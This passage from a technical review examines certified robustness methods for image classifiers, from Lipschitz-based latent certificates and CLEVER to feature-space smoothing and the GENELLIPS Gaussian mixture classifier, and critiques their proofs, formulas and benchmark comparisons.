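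- **Latent noise.** The encoder processes the picture once, and the classifier votes on noisy copies of the resulting vector. The theorem certifies the label against changes to that vector, so the radius is in latent units. A tiny change to the picture could still move the vector further than that.
- **Latent margin.** The system adds no noise. It finds how far the vector can move before its label changes, and divides that distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The result is a radius for the picture, provided that the constant is correct. The Gaussian mixture classifier of Emmanouilidis and colleagues works this way.

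*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the input vector of a generator, a network that turns a vector into a picture. A classifier then labels the generated pictures. The certificate covers only pictures that the generator can make from nearby vectors. An ordinary adversarial perturbation usually produces a picture that the generator cannot make, so the certificate does not apply to it.

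Latent radii from different encoders are not comparable. Multiplying every feature by 10 and adjusting the classifier to match makes the latent radius ten times as large, but the system is exactly as easy to fool as before.

### From a latent radius to an input radius

Let e be the encoder. Suppose the classifier gives the same label to every vector less than ρ away from e(x), and that for every picture x′ within distance r of x,

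‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

If x′ is also less than ρ/L from x, the right-hand side is less than ρ, so e(x′) is less than ρ from e(x) and the label stays the same. The certified input radius is therefore the smaller of ρ/L and r. The limit r matters because the encoder may stretch distances much more outside the ball in which L holds.

If the certified latent radius is ρ = 1 and the encoder's Lipschitz constant is L = 2, the certified input radius is ρ/L = 0.5. If the Lipschitz bound has been checked only within 0.3 of the input, the certified radius is 0.3.

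If L is really 4, the proof allows a radius of only 0.25, half the claimed 0.5. An attacker who finds the direction in which the encoder stretches most can change the picture by 0.3 and move the latent vector by 1.2, outside the certified latent ball. The label may stay the same, because the vector may not have moved towards another class. But if it moved straight towards the nearest boundary, the certificate is false.

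Overestimating L makes the radius smaller than necessary but keeps it sound. For example, using L = 8 when the true value is 4 shrinks the radius to 0.125. A proof therefore needs an upper bound on L rather than an estimate that might be too low.

### Why L is hard to bound

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. This bound is valid but usually far too large, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. If each of 50 layers stretches distances by at most 1.5, the product is about 640 million, and a latent radius of 1 becomes an input radius of less than two billionths.

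A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one picture, can be much smaller than the global one. But computing it exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so no known method does it efficiently for large networks in general.

Another difficulty is that many pretrained encoders use transformers, whose attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying them together. The output can therefore change faster and faster as the inputs grow, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a finite constant exists for real pictures, but it may be very large. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), no transformer is known to have been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Some researchers avoid the problem by designing networks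 with small Lipschitz constants, as in *LipNeXt* (2026), but that does not help someone who wants to use an existing encoder.

### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating the local Lipschitz constant, L, instead of bounding it. Their score, CLEVER, applies the margin method to the encoder and classifier as one network. L is the greatest length of the margin's gradient within a ball around the picture, and the score is either the margin divided by L or the ball's radius, whichever is smaller.

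CLEVER estimates L in three steps:

1. Draw random points in the ball, compute the gradient's length at each, and keep the largest value.
2. Repeat this for many batches of points.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, and use its upper limit as L.

The reverse Weibull is the only distribution with a finite upper limit among those that extreme value theory predicts for the maximum of a large sample. The fit is meant to extrapolate from the steepest slopes in the sample to the steepest slope in the whole ball. One ImageNet test used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or about 205,000 gradients.

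Ian Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the counterexample of a vulnerable network with a staircase function in front that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 steps. The rounding barely changes the image, so the network remains about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

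A staircase function has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow fixed this by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. Suppose the input is a single number and the ramps take up a millionth of its range. Then there is a 98% chance that 20,000 random points all miss the ramps, although the slope there is a million times that of the original network. Computer rounding can flatten gradients in a similar way, and CLEVER does not detect this.

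Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works and can therefore ignore the rounding step when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did to break defences. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 with each colour rounded to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look more robust. An attack needed an average perturbation of 0.206 on the unprotected network, which is consistent with the score being a lower bound.

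This answers the staircase example for anyone who knows the staircase is there, but not Goodfellow's general objection, because a network can have unintended steep regions that random points are unlikely to hit.

Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but it gives a proof with a known probability of error because it estimates a probability, whereas CLEVER estimates a maximum. If 100,000 noisy copies all miss a region, that region almost certainly has a tiny share of the probability and can barely change the vote. It could still contain a gradient of any size, so CLEVER's use of extreme value theory to estimate the maximum depends on assuming that the unseen gradients follow the pattern of the sampled ones.

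*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates test results from formal guarantees. Its detector uses a local estimate of L to reject suspicious pictures. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every tested adversarial example within the size limit, but the estimate was high enough for a formal guarantee in only 62% to 82% of cases.

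### Feature-Space Smoothing

Adding noise to the input avoids the need for the Lipschitz constant, and it can certify features as well as labels. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the picture, encodes each noisy copy, scales each feature vector to length 1, and averages the results. The guarantee covers changes to pixels because the noise is added to the picture, not to the features as the method's name suggests.

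The guarantee concerns cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let c be the average similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean picture, and let S = (1 + c)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. For any perturbation of length t, the similarity between the attacked picture's averaged features and the clean picture's original features is at least

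2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − t/σ) − 1,

as long as this is positive. The proof uses the result of Salman and colleagues that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Their result holds for any score between 0 and 1, not only for the probability of a label.

If σ = 0.5 and the average similarity is 0.8, then S is 0.9. After a perturbation of length 0.25, the similarity is still at least 0.57, and it stays above 0.5 for any perturbation shorter than 0.30.

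Similar features do not guarantee the same label. Suppose a system matches pictures to captions, and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.20 to a wrong one. If the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the attacked features must keep a similarity of at least 0.987 to the clean ones to rule out a switch to the wrong caption, so a lower bound of 0.57 is not enough.

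Pretrained encoders usually perform poorly on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged but added a small denoiser before it and a network after it to correct the features. They trained these additions on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on 2,500 others from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each test image. The table shows results at σ = 0.5 for three encoders trained on images and text. The feature radius is the distance within which similarity stays above 0.5.

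| Encoder | Average feature radius, encoder alone | Average feature radius, with additions | Labels certified at 1.0, Feature-Space Smoothing | Labels certified at 1.0, ordinary smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 64.0% | 67.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 57.3% | 54.5% |

For labels, the method does about as well as ordinary smoothing. These percentages are for 50 classes, so they can't be compared with results for all 1,000.

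Many labels have a radius of 1.0, although the average feature radius is about half that. Xia and colleagues explain this by noting that features can move a long way without crossing a boundary between classes. By their formulas, however, this can add at most 0.34 to the radius at this noise level, and only 9.2% of pictures had a feature radius of 0.625 or more with CLIP. Most of the difference must come from the final layer, which they trained on the 50 classes and whose output is evidently steadier under noise than the encoder's features.

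Matching pictures to captions was much harder, as the example above suggests. With σ = 0.25, SigLIP 2 found the right caption for 67.7% of clean pictures, but Xia and colleagues could certify only 20.6% at radius 0.25.

The published radii use the estimated value of S, without the lower confidence bound that the paper applies to ordinary smoothing. Adding the bound would be easy. For 10,000 copies and a 0.1% risk of error, a standard bound lowers S from 0.90 to about 0.88, which reduces the radius in the first example from 0.30 to 0.25.

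Xia and colleagues also put their smoothed encoders into language models that describe pictures. Under one attack, LLaVA-1.5 captioned 63 of 100 pictures correctly with a smoothed encoder and 1 without one. This result is purely empirical. The system averaged only eight noisy copies, and the attack could change every pixel value by 16 levels, which can amount to an ℓ2 norm of 24 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

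### Aligning features along diffusion paths

Features can also make input noise work better without being part of the proof. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues trained an encoder, rRCM, to produce similar features for a picture at every noise level from clean to very noisy. A diffusion model can follow a fixed path from noise to a clean picture, and rRCM learns to recognise neighbouring points on the same path. Training approximates these points by adding the same noise vector to a picture at two slightly different strengths, so it doesn't need a diffusion model.

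For each pair of points u and v, the loss is

−log[exp(s(u, v)/0.2) / Σ exp(s(u, v′)/0.2)],

where s is the cosine similarity of their features and the sum runs over v and the corresponding points from the other pictures in the batch. The loss falls when u's features are close to v's and far from those of other pictures. If the similarity is 0.9 to v and 0.3 to the only other picture, the loss is 0.05. If the similarity to v is only 0.5, the loss is 0.31. A second loss of the same form compares differently cropped or recoloured versions of clean pictures, which helps the encoder learn what they show.

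The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder and a final layer on labelled noisy images, using Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty. At test time, one run of this network replaces both the denoiser and the classifier. The method uses the ordinary smoothing certificate, so the certificate's validity does not depend on how well the features align.

The table shows the results on 500 ImageNet pictures. The deeper rRCM used 100,000 noisy copies, and the other systems used 10,000.

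| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% | 52 min 20 s |
| rRCM | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| rRCM, deeper network | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

The saving in time is large and convincing. The accuracy comparison is less favourable to rRCM than it looks, because Lei and colleagues reran the older methods with a smaller classifier and gave DensePure 5 votes instead of 40. With larger classifiers, one-step denoising had already beaten the deeper rRCM at radius 0.5, and DensePure had beaten it at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, rRCM's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.4%, compared with 55.0% for one-step denoising in the same test.

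### Noise shaped like the data

All the certificates for images so far cover every direction in pixel space equally. Someone who isn't worried about an attacker may care more about natural changes, such as whether a diagnosis would stay the same if a lesion on an X-ray were slightly larger. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) therefore shapes the noise to match the differences between similar images.

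For each picture x, the method finds its 500 nearest neighbours in the training data and computes their covariance matrix. This gives the directions in which the neighbours differ and a standard deviation for each. The method adds Gaussian noise along those directions only, in proportion to the standard deviations. Dividing the coordinate along each direction by that direction's standard deviation gives the noise equal variance in all of them, so the smoothing theorem applies in the rescaled coordinates. In the original coordinates, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid.

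If the neighbours have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a certificate with a rescaled radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 1.5 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second.

The certificate covers no change outside the chosen directions, and the method uses at most 500 of an image's 150,528 dimensions. Almost any adversarial perturbation will have some component outside those directions, so the certificate offers essentially no protection against pixel attacks.

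Niazi and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. With σ = 1, the shaped noise gave 86% certified accuracy and ordinary noise gave 45%, which the classifier reached by answering "no smile" almost every time. But at the same σ, the shaped noise was much weaker, with a typical length of 60 compared with 388. The researchers therefore repeated the test with noise of equal length:

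| Noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all 150,528 dimensions | 80% | 47% |
| Equal in the chosen directions only | 89% | 82% |
| Shaped by the neighbours | 91% | 86% |

Most of the gain at σ = 1 comes from leaving out the other directions, which also removes the protection against pixel attacks. Shaping the noise adds four points, or four pictures in a test of 100. Certified accuracy here counts every correctly classified picture with a positive radius, however small, and the two certificates cover regions of different shapes. The figures therefore show that the classifier tolerates natural variation better than pixel noise, but they don't establish which certificate is stronger.

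Niazi and colleagues used the same method to shape the noise added to a latent vector of visual concepts, which a pretrained network extracts from ImageNet pictures. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.8% with shaped noise and zero with ordinary noise. These certificates cover changes to the concept vector. They extend to changes in the picture only if there is a bound on how much those changes can alter the encoder's output.

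The proof keeps the covariance matrix fixed at the one computed for x. A deployed system that receives an altered picture does not have x, so it would use the altered picture's neighbours and get a different matrix. The certificate would then no longer apply, which is the same problem as choosing σ separately for each picture. The method is therefore better suited to auditing a classifier on known pictures than to defending it.

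Whether the chosen directions are semantic depends on the data. The faces in the celebrity photographs are aligned, so moving along these directions can open a mouth or change a skin tone. In ordinary photographs, the same object can appear anywhere in the frame, and Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that distance between pixel values is then a poor measure of how similar two pictures are.

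## A Gaussian mixture classifier on pretrained features

In May 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues published GENELLIPS, a system in which a pretrained encoder turns a picture into a vector and a standard statistical classifier called ELLIPS labels the vector. The method adds no noise to the picture or its features. ELLIPS is simple enough that a formula gives a distance within which its label cannot change. Dividing that distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a radius for the picture.

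### Choosing the class

ELLIPS fits one Gaussian to each class. From the training vectors of class i it computes their mean μ_i, their covariance matrix Σ_i and the class's share of the data π_i. A new vector z then gets a score for each class,

score_i(z) = −(z − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (z − μ_i) − log det Σ_i + 2 log π_i,

and the highest score wins.

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance with a minus sign. This distance measures how many standard deviations a point is from the mean, so a step of a given length matters less in a direction where the class is widely spread. The log-determinant lowers the score of a class that covers a large volume, because its probability is spread more thinly. The last term raises the score of common classes.

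Apart from a constant, the score is twice the logarithm of the class's prior times its Gaussian density. ELLIPS therefore applies Bayes' theorem, as the diffusion classifiers do, but with an exact formula for the likelihood. Statisticians call this method quadratic discriminant analysis.

Suppose two equally common classes have means (0,0) and (4,0) and share the identity covariance matrix. The point (1,0) lies at squared distances of 1 and 9 from the two means. The other terms cancel, so the classifier picks the first class with a margin of 8.

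### From the margin to a radius

Let a be the winning class and b a rival. If the vector moves from z to z + δ, expanding the squares shows how a's lead over b changes:

lead(z + δ) = lead(z) + 2δ·g + δᵀWδ,

where g = Σ_b⁻¹(z − μ_b) − Σ_a⁻¹(z − μ_a) and W = Σ_b⁻¹ − Σ_a⁻¹.

The vector 2g is the gradient of the lead, and W describes its curvature. A move of length t changes the gradient term by at most 2t‖g‖, and the curvature term is at least t² times the smallest eigenvalue of W. Let m be the smallest lead over any rival, c the largest ‖g‖ and λ the smallest of all the eigenvalues. Every lead is then at least

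m − 2ct + λt².

If λ is negative, solving for the t at which this reaches zero gives the radius. If λ is zero or positive, the last term can only help, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues drop it. One formula covers both cases:

R = m / (c + √(c² + max(−λ, 0) · m)).

In the example, g = (−4, 0) and W = 0, so R = 8/(4 + 4) = 1. The boundary is the vertical line through (2,0), which is exactly 1 away.

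The formula is not always exact. The table keeps the point and the two means but changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | m | c | λ | Certified radius | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Winning class has variance 4 in both directions | 6.0 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Winning class has variance 0.01 in the second direction | 12.6 | 4.0 | −99 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
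| A third class has its mean at (0,20) | 8.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The second row loses a little radius because the formula ignores helpful curvature. In the third row, the winning class is so thin in one direction that a short step that way takes the point many standard deviations from the class mean. Most of the radius lost in the third row reflects a real weakness of the classifier.

The radius in the last row is smaller than it needs to be because the formula combines the smallest lead, which comes from the nearby rival, with the largest gradient, which comes from the distant one. Computing a radius for each rival separately and keeping the smallest would give the correct value of 1, with little extra computation. The shortfall is smaller when all the rivals are about equally far away.

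This proof does not require Gaussian data, because ELLIPS compares quadratic functions and the algebra holds for any means and covariances. The latent radius remains valid even if a poor fit to the data makes some labels wrong.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, published in November 2026 by Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, describes a classifier that gives each vector the label of the nearest prototype, a stored example of a class. The certified latent radius is half the difference between the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class and the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class. With prototypes at the two means, the radius at (1,0) is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, as before. At (1,3), which is just as far from the boundary, the prototype formula gives only 0.54, while ELLIPS still gives 1. In 128 dimensions, a typical member of a class with unit variances lies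 about 11 away from the line through the means, and at that distance the prototype radius for a point 1 from the boundary shrinks to about 0.17.

### Tests on artificial mixtures

Emmanouilidis and colleagues first tested ELLIPS without an encoder, on two-dimensional mixtures of up to ten classes with means on a circle. Its certified accuracy was close to its accuracy under PGD, a standard attack that takes many small gradient steps. This is good evidence that the latent radius is usually near the true distance, at least in two dimensions.

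One of these mixtures, which has two classes with unit variances and means 4 apart, is the Gaussian example from the section on when robust classifiers can exist. The maximum robust accuracy any classifier can achieve on it at radius 1 is 84.1%, and ELLIPS's certified accuracy equals this maximum.

ELLIPS also certified more points than randomized smoothing with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each input. With two classes and equal covariances, however, smoothing's certificate is also exact, apart from sampling error and a limit on the radius it can certify, so any large gap in that case comes from one of these or from the choice of σ.

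For other mixtures, ELLIPS is not necessarily the most robust choice, because classifying by Bayes' theorem maximises clean accuracy. Suppose the first class in the example makes up 90% of the data. ELLIPS moves the boundary from 2 to 2.55, but the best boundary against an attacker who can move inputs by up to 1 is at 3.10. According to *Certifiably Robust Classifiers for Gaussian Mixtures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, an earlier version of the paper, submitted anonymously to ICML, Dobriban and colleagues have found the best robust classifier for two or three classes, but the general case is open. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025) proves that an ordinary network can also learn to be robust on a two-class problem with round clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another.

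### How many examples the fit needs

The true means and covariances are unknown, so ELLIPS estimates them. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that the radius computed from the estimates differs from the one computed from the true values by at most order (d/n)^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples in the smallest class.

Bringing this down to ε requires n of order d/ε⁴, but the paper concludes that n of order (d/ε)^(1/4) is enough. For 128 dimensions and an error of 0.1, the correct formula gives about 1.3 million examples per class, while the paper's gives six. A covariance matrix estimated from six examples in 128 dimensions is not invertible, and the proof assumes that n is larger than d.

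The earlier version said the number of examples needed was of order (d/ε)^(9/2), or about 10¹⁴ in the same case. The May paper's appendix still describes experiments meant to confirm that formula, but the fitted coefficients are missing. In three of the twelve combinations of sample size and dimension, there are no more examples than dimensions, so the covariance matrices have no inverse.

The rate of (d/n)^(1/4) also has problems. One lemma bounds the error in the log-determinant by d^(3/2)/n^(1/2), but a later step uses d^(3/2)/n^(3/2) instead and drops it as negligible. Keeping the correct term would raise the required n to d³/ε⁴. However, the factor of ε⁴ comes from a crude bound on the difference between two square roots, and a sharper bound would reduce it to ε² when c is not close to zero.

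These errors do not affect the certificates, because the latent radius is valid for whatever means and covariances the classifier uses. The theorem only shows how close the learned classifier's radius comes to an ideal classifier's.

### Fine-tuning the features

ELLIPS suits features whose classes are far apart and spread about equally in all directions. Ordinary encoders do not arrange their features this way, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues trained a small network on top of an existing encoder, FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues made FARE-4 in 2024 by taking a version of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, and training it to resist attacks.

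FARE-4 itself stays frozen. Its output passes through two trainable layers and then a linear layer that reduces it to 128 features. For CIFAR-10, the training loss is

L = L_MCR² + λ_iso · Σ_k ‖C_k − (tr C_k / d) I‖²,

where C_k is the covariance of class k in the current batch, tr C_k is the sum of its variances, d is 128, and the norm squares and adds up all the entries of the matrix.

Maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²) is a loss that encourages the features as a whole to spread out while each class stays compact. It tends to place each class near its own low-dimensional subspace, at right angles to the subspaces of the other classes.

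The second term promotes isotropy, meaning equal variance in every direction. It compares each covariance matrix with an isotropic one with the same average variance. If a class has variances of 3 and 1 in two directions, the average is 2 and the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. The thin class in the table above shows why isotropy matters for the radius.

The two losses partly conflict, since MCR² compresses each class into a few directions while isotropy requires it to spread equally across all 128. The plotted CIFAR-10 spectra still fall quickly from the widest direction to the narrowest, which suggests that the classes stayed uneven.

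ImageNet has 1,000 classes and needed a third loss, the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For each class, training draws random vectors z̃ from a Gaussian with the class's mean and identity covariance, and compares them with the real features z:

MMD² = average k(z, z′) + average k(z̃, z̃′) − 2 · average k(z, z̃).

The similarity k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/(2s²)) is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and s controls the distance scale. If the two sets have the same distribution, similarities within and between them are about equal and the loss is near zero. The fixed covariance also determines the size of each cluster. The isotropy penalty can't do this, because it is zero for a class that has shrunk to a single point.

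How close the classes come to being Gaussian, and what the remaining mismatch costs in certified accuracy, is the subject of the next section.

### Results

GENELLIPS has a clean accuracy of 90.14% on CIFAR-10. Its reported certified accuracy is 84.5% at radius 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. The best competing figures in the paper's comparison are 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5% at the same radii.

That comparison includes only SmoothAdv and DRT, a method that smooths an ensemble of networks. It omits every method that uses a diffusion model, although the paper's ImageNet comparison has two. The table adds results from earlier sections.

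| Method | In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | yes | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| DRT, best version | yes | 60.2% | 39.5% |
| DensePure | no | 64.6% | 37.4% |
| DiffSmooth | no | 65.6% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the hardest noise | no | 62.8% | 46.6% |
| APNDC | no | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| GENELLIPS | yes | 78.2% | 40.5% |

With these methods included, GENELLIPS still has the highest figure at 0.5, but two others have higher figures at 1.0. The figures in the SmoothAdv row are also lower than the 58% and 38% that Salman and colleagues published.

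On ImageNet, GENELLIPS reached a certified accuracy of 45.7% at radius 1.0 and 31.1% at 2.0. DensePure reached 67.0% and 42.2%, and one-step denoising reached 54.3% and 29.5%. The best results among the other compared methods that use no diffusion model were 45.0% and 30.4%, less than one percentage point below GENELLIPS at each radius. The adapter method, which also uses no diffusion model but was not in the comparison, did far better than GENELLIPS at 1.0. The comparison does not include clean accuracy or results at radius 0.5.

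Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the encoder. CLIP was trained on a vast set of web images, and FARE-4 then added adversarial training. The smoothed networks in the comparison had no similar pretraining. A fairer test would use the same encoder with randomized smoothing, but the paper does not report one.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues also compared the time needed for one ImageNet picture:

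| Method | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|
| DensePure | 36.5 |
| One-step denoising | 25.6 |
| Randomized smoothing | 3.0 |
| GENELLIPS | 2.7 |

GENELLIPS is 9 to 13 times as fast as the diffusion methods here, but only about 10% faster than ordinary smoothing. Apart from estimating the Lipschitz constant, it only encodes the picture once and evaluates a formula, so nearly all the time must go into that estimate. A user who wants only a label can skip it. GENELLIPS can then label a picture with a single run of the encoder and never abstains, unlike a smoothed classifier.

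### From the latent radius to the picture

With L as the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the certified radius for the picture is

R = m / (L · (c + √(c² + max(−λ, 0) · m))).

The paper prints two other formulas. The one in the theorem multiplies only the square root by L, not c. The one in the appendix multiplies both by L, but also by an extra factor of λ. With m = 8, c = 4, λ = 0 and L = 2, the correct radius is 0.5. The theorem's formula gives 0.67, and the appendix's divides by zero. The earlier version of the paper contains both formulas.

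The extra λ is clearly a slip, because the proof doesn't use it. The misplaced L is more serious, because the theorem's formula overstates the radius by a factor of up to two whenever L is above 1. If the experiments used that formula, some of the reported certified accuracies could be too high even if the value of L was exact.

L is only an estimate, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues compute it with CLEVER. They report using 1,000 samples and a confidence level of 99.9% in the earlier version, but leave these settings out of the May paper. Unlike the 99.9% in randomized smoothing, this confidence level does not limit the probability of a false certificate. If the encoder is unusually steep in 0.1% of the neighbourhood, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 samples miss that region.

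More samples would help but would remove the speed advantage. The ImageNet test of CLEVER in the previous section used about 205,000 gradients. If running time grows in proportion to the number of samples, GENELLIPS would take more than nine hours per picture with that many.

CLEVER was designed for the margin, which is a single number, whereas GENELLIPS needs the greatest stretch of a 128-dimensional vector in any direction, which is harder to find. A claim about radius 2.0 also requires sampling points from a ball of at least that radius, but the reported settings do not include the ball's size.

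Khan and colleagues prove the same rule for dividing a latent radius by L, and train their encoder with a penalty whenever it stretches the distance between a picture and a noisy copy by more than a target of 0.032. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded the target, and the average stretch was 0.081. They call their robustness empirical, not certified, because a value measured on samples can only be a lower bound on the true constant. Their caution seems justified. For their CIFAR-10 prototype classifier, an attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.194 to change a label, with or without the penalty.

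Zhang and colleagues partly address the same weakness in their detector by estimating L several times and keeping the largest estimate. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of attacks that the detector provably catches by up to 34.8 percentage points, but it also caused more false alarms and increased the running time. The same change would make GENELLIPS more cautious by shrinking its radii, though the radii still wouldn't be proven.

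With the correct formula, doubling L halves every certified radius. If the true constant were twice the estimate for every picture, only pictures with a reported radius of at least 1.0 would have a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certified accuracy at 0.5 would then fall from 78.2% to 40.5%, the lowest of any method in the CIFAR-10 table.

An attack inside the certified radii could expose such an error. Emmanouilidis and colleagues ran attacks on the artificial mixtures, which involve neither an encoder nor L. They report no attacks for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

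## What a wrong model of the data does to certified accuracy

GENELLIPS fits one Gaussian to each class of latent vectors, but the vectors of real pictures are never exactly Gaussian. Emmanouilidis and colleagues proved a limit on how much certified accuracy this mismatch can cost. Let P be the true distribution of the latent vectors and Q the fitted Gaussian mixture. If KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then

certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √(ε/2).

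Here KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(p(z)/q(z)) over vectors z drawn from P, where p and q are the two densities.

The proof uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set. Let C be the set of latent vectors that the classifier certifies at the chosen radius. The paper defines certified accuracy as the probability of C, and the bound takes three lines:

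1. Q(C) − P(C) ≤ TV(P, Q), by the definition of total variation distance.
2. TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2), which is Pinsker's inequality.
3. KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε, so P(C) ≥ Q(C) − √(ε/2).

### How much the bound allows

Certified accuracy can fall by up to 10 percentage points when ε = 0.02. At ε = 2, it can fall by 100 points, so the bound is uninformative.

Small errors add up in many dimensions. Suppose a class is Gaussian with unit variances in 128 dimensions, and the fitted mean is wrong by 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, or 128 × 0.1²/2 = 0.64. If every class has an error of this size and the classes barely overlap, ε for the whole mixture is also about 0.64, and the bound allows a loss of 57 points.

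Part of this loss comes from Pinsker's inequality. For two Gaussians that differ only in their means, the exact total variation distance is 2Φ(√(ε/2)) − 1, which is about 0.43 in this example. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−ε)), is also general, and *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) uses the smaller of this bound and Pinsker's. The table gives the largest possible loss in percentage points.

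| ε | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Exact distance for a shifted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.64 | 57 | 69 | 43 |
| 2 | 100 | 93 | 68 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 | 84 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber bound up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 100 points, but a guarantee that certified accuracy has fallen by no more than 93 points is of little use.

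Even the exact distance usually overstates the loss, because it describes the worst possible set rather than the certified one. Suppose the fitted mixture has two classes with unit variances and means 4 apart along the first coordinate. At radius 1, ELLIPS certifies the 84% of vectors that lie more than 1 from the boundary. If the true means differ from the fitted ones by 0.1 in every coordinate, the certified share falls by at most 2.5 points, because only the first coordinate affects the distance to the boundary. If both means moved the same total distance, 1.13, straight towards the boundary, the share would fall by 36 points.

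Even if every class is exactly Gaussian, sampling error alone can make the bound useless. In 128 dimensions, ELLIPS has to estimate 8,384 means, variances and covariances for each class. If it uses the ordinary sample estimates, the expected KL divergence with CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures per class is about 0.9 nats, which allows a loss of 66 points. With ImageNet's roughly 1,300 pictures per class, it is about 3.8 nats, and the bound no longer limits the loss.

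### What the bound assumes, and what it leaves out

A pointwise certificate doesn't require a perfect Gaussian mixture, although the theorem states the certified radius only for ε = 0. As the previous section explained, the latent radius holds for any means and covariances, however large ε is. Like a bad denoiser, a bad mixture can lower certified accuracy but can't make a latent certificate false.

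The bound also does not depend on whether the certified labels are correct, because P and Q describe vectors without labels. Suppose the encoder places cats exactly where the mixture has its dog component, and dogs where it has its cat component. If the two classes are equally common, P and Q are identical and ε is zero, yet almost every certified label is wrong. The theorem therefore limits the change in the share of pictures that are certified, but not the change in certified accuracy, which normally means the share that are both certified and correct.

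This is easy to fix by comparing distributions of labelled vectors. The same three lines then apply to the set of vectors that ELLIPS both certifies and labels correctly. If the class proportions match, the new ε is the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions of each class, averaged over the classes. The new ε is never smaller than the old one.

The proof also assumes that the latent vector alone determines whether a picture is certified. This is true for a radius in latent space, but a radius in pixel space also depends on the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which can differ between two pictures with the same latent vector. The bound therefore covers changes to the picture only if the same constant is used for all pictures.

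### Passing a normality test does not bound ε

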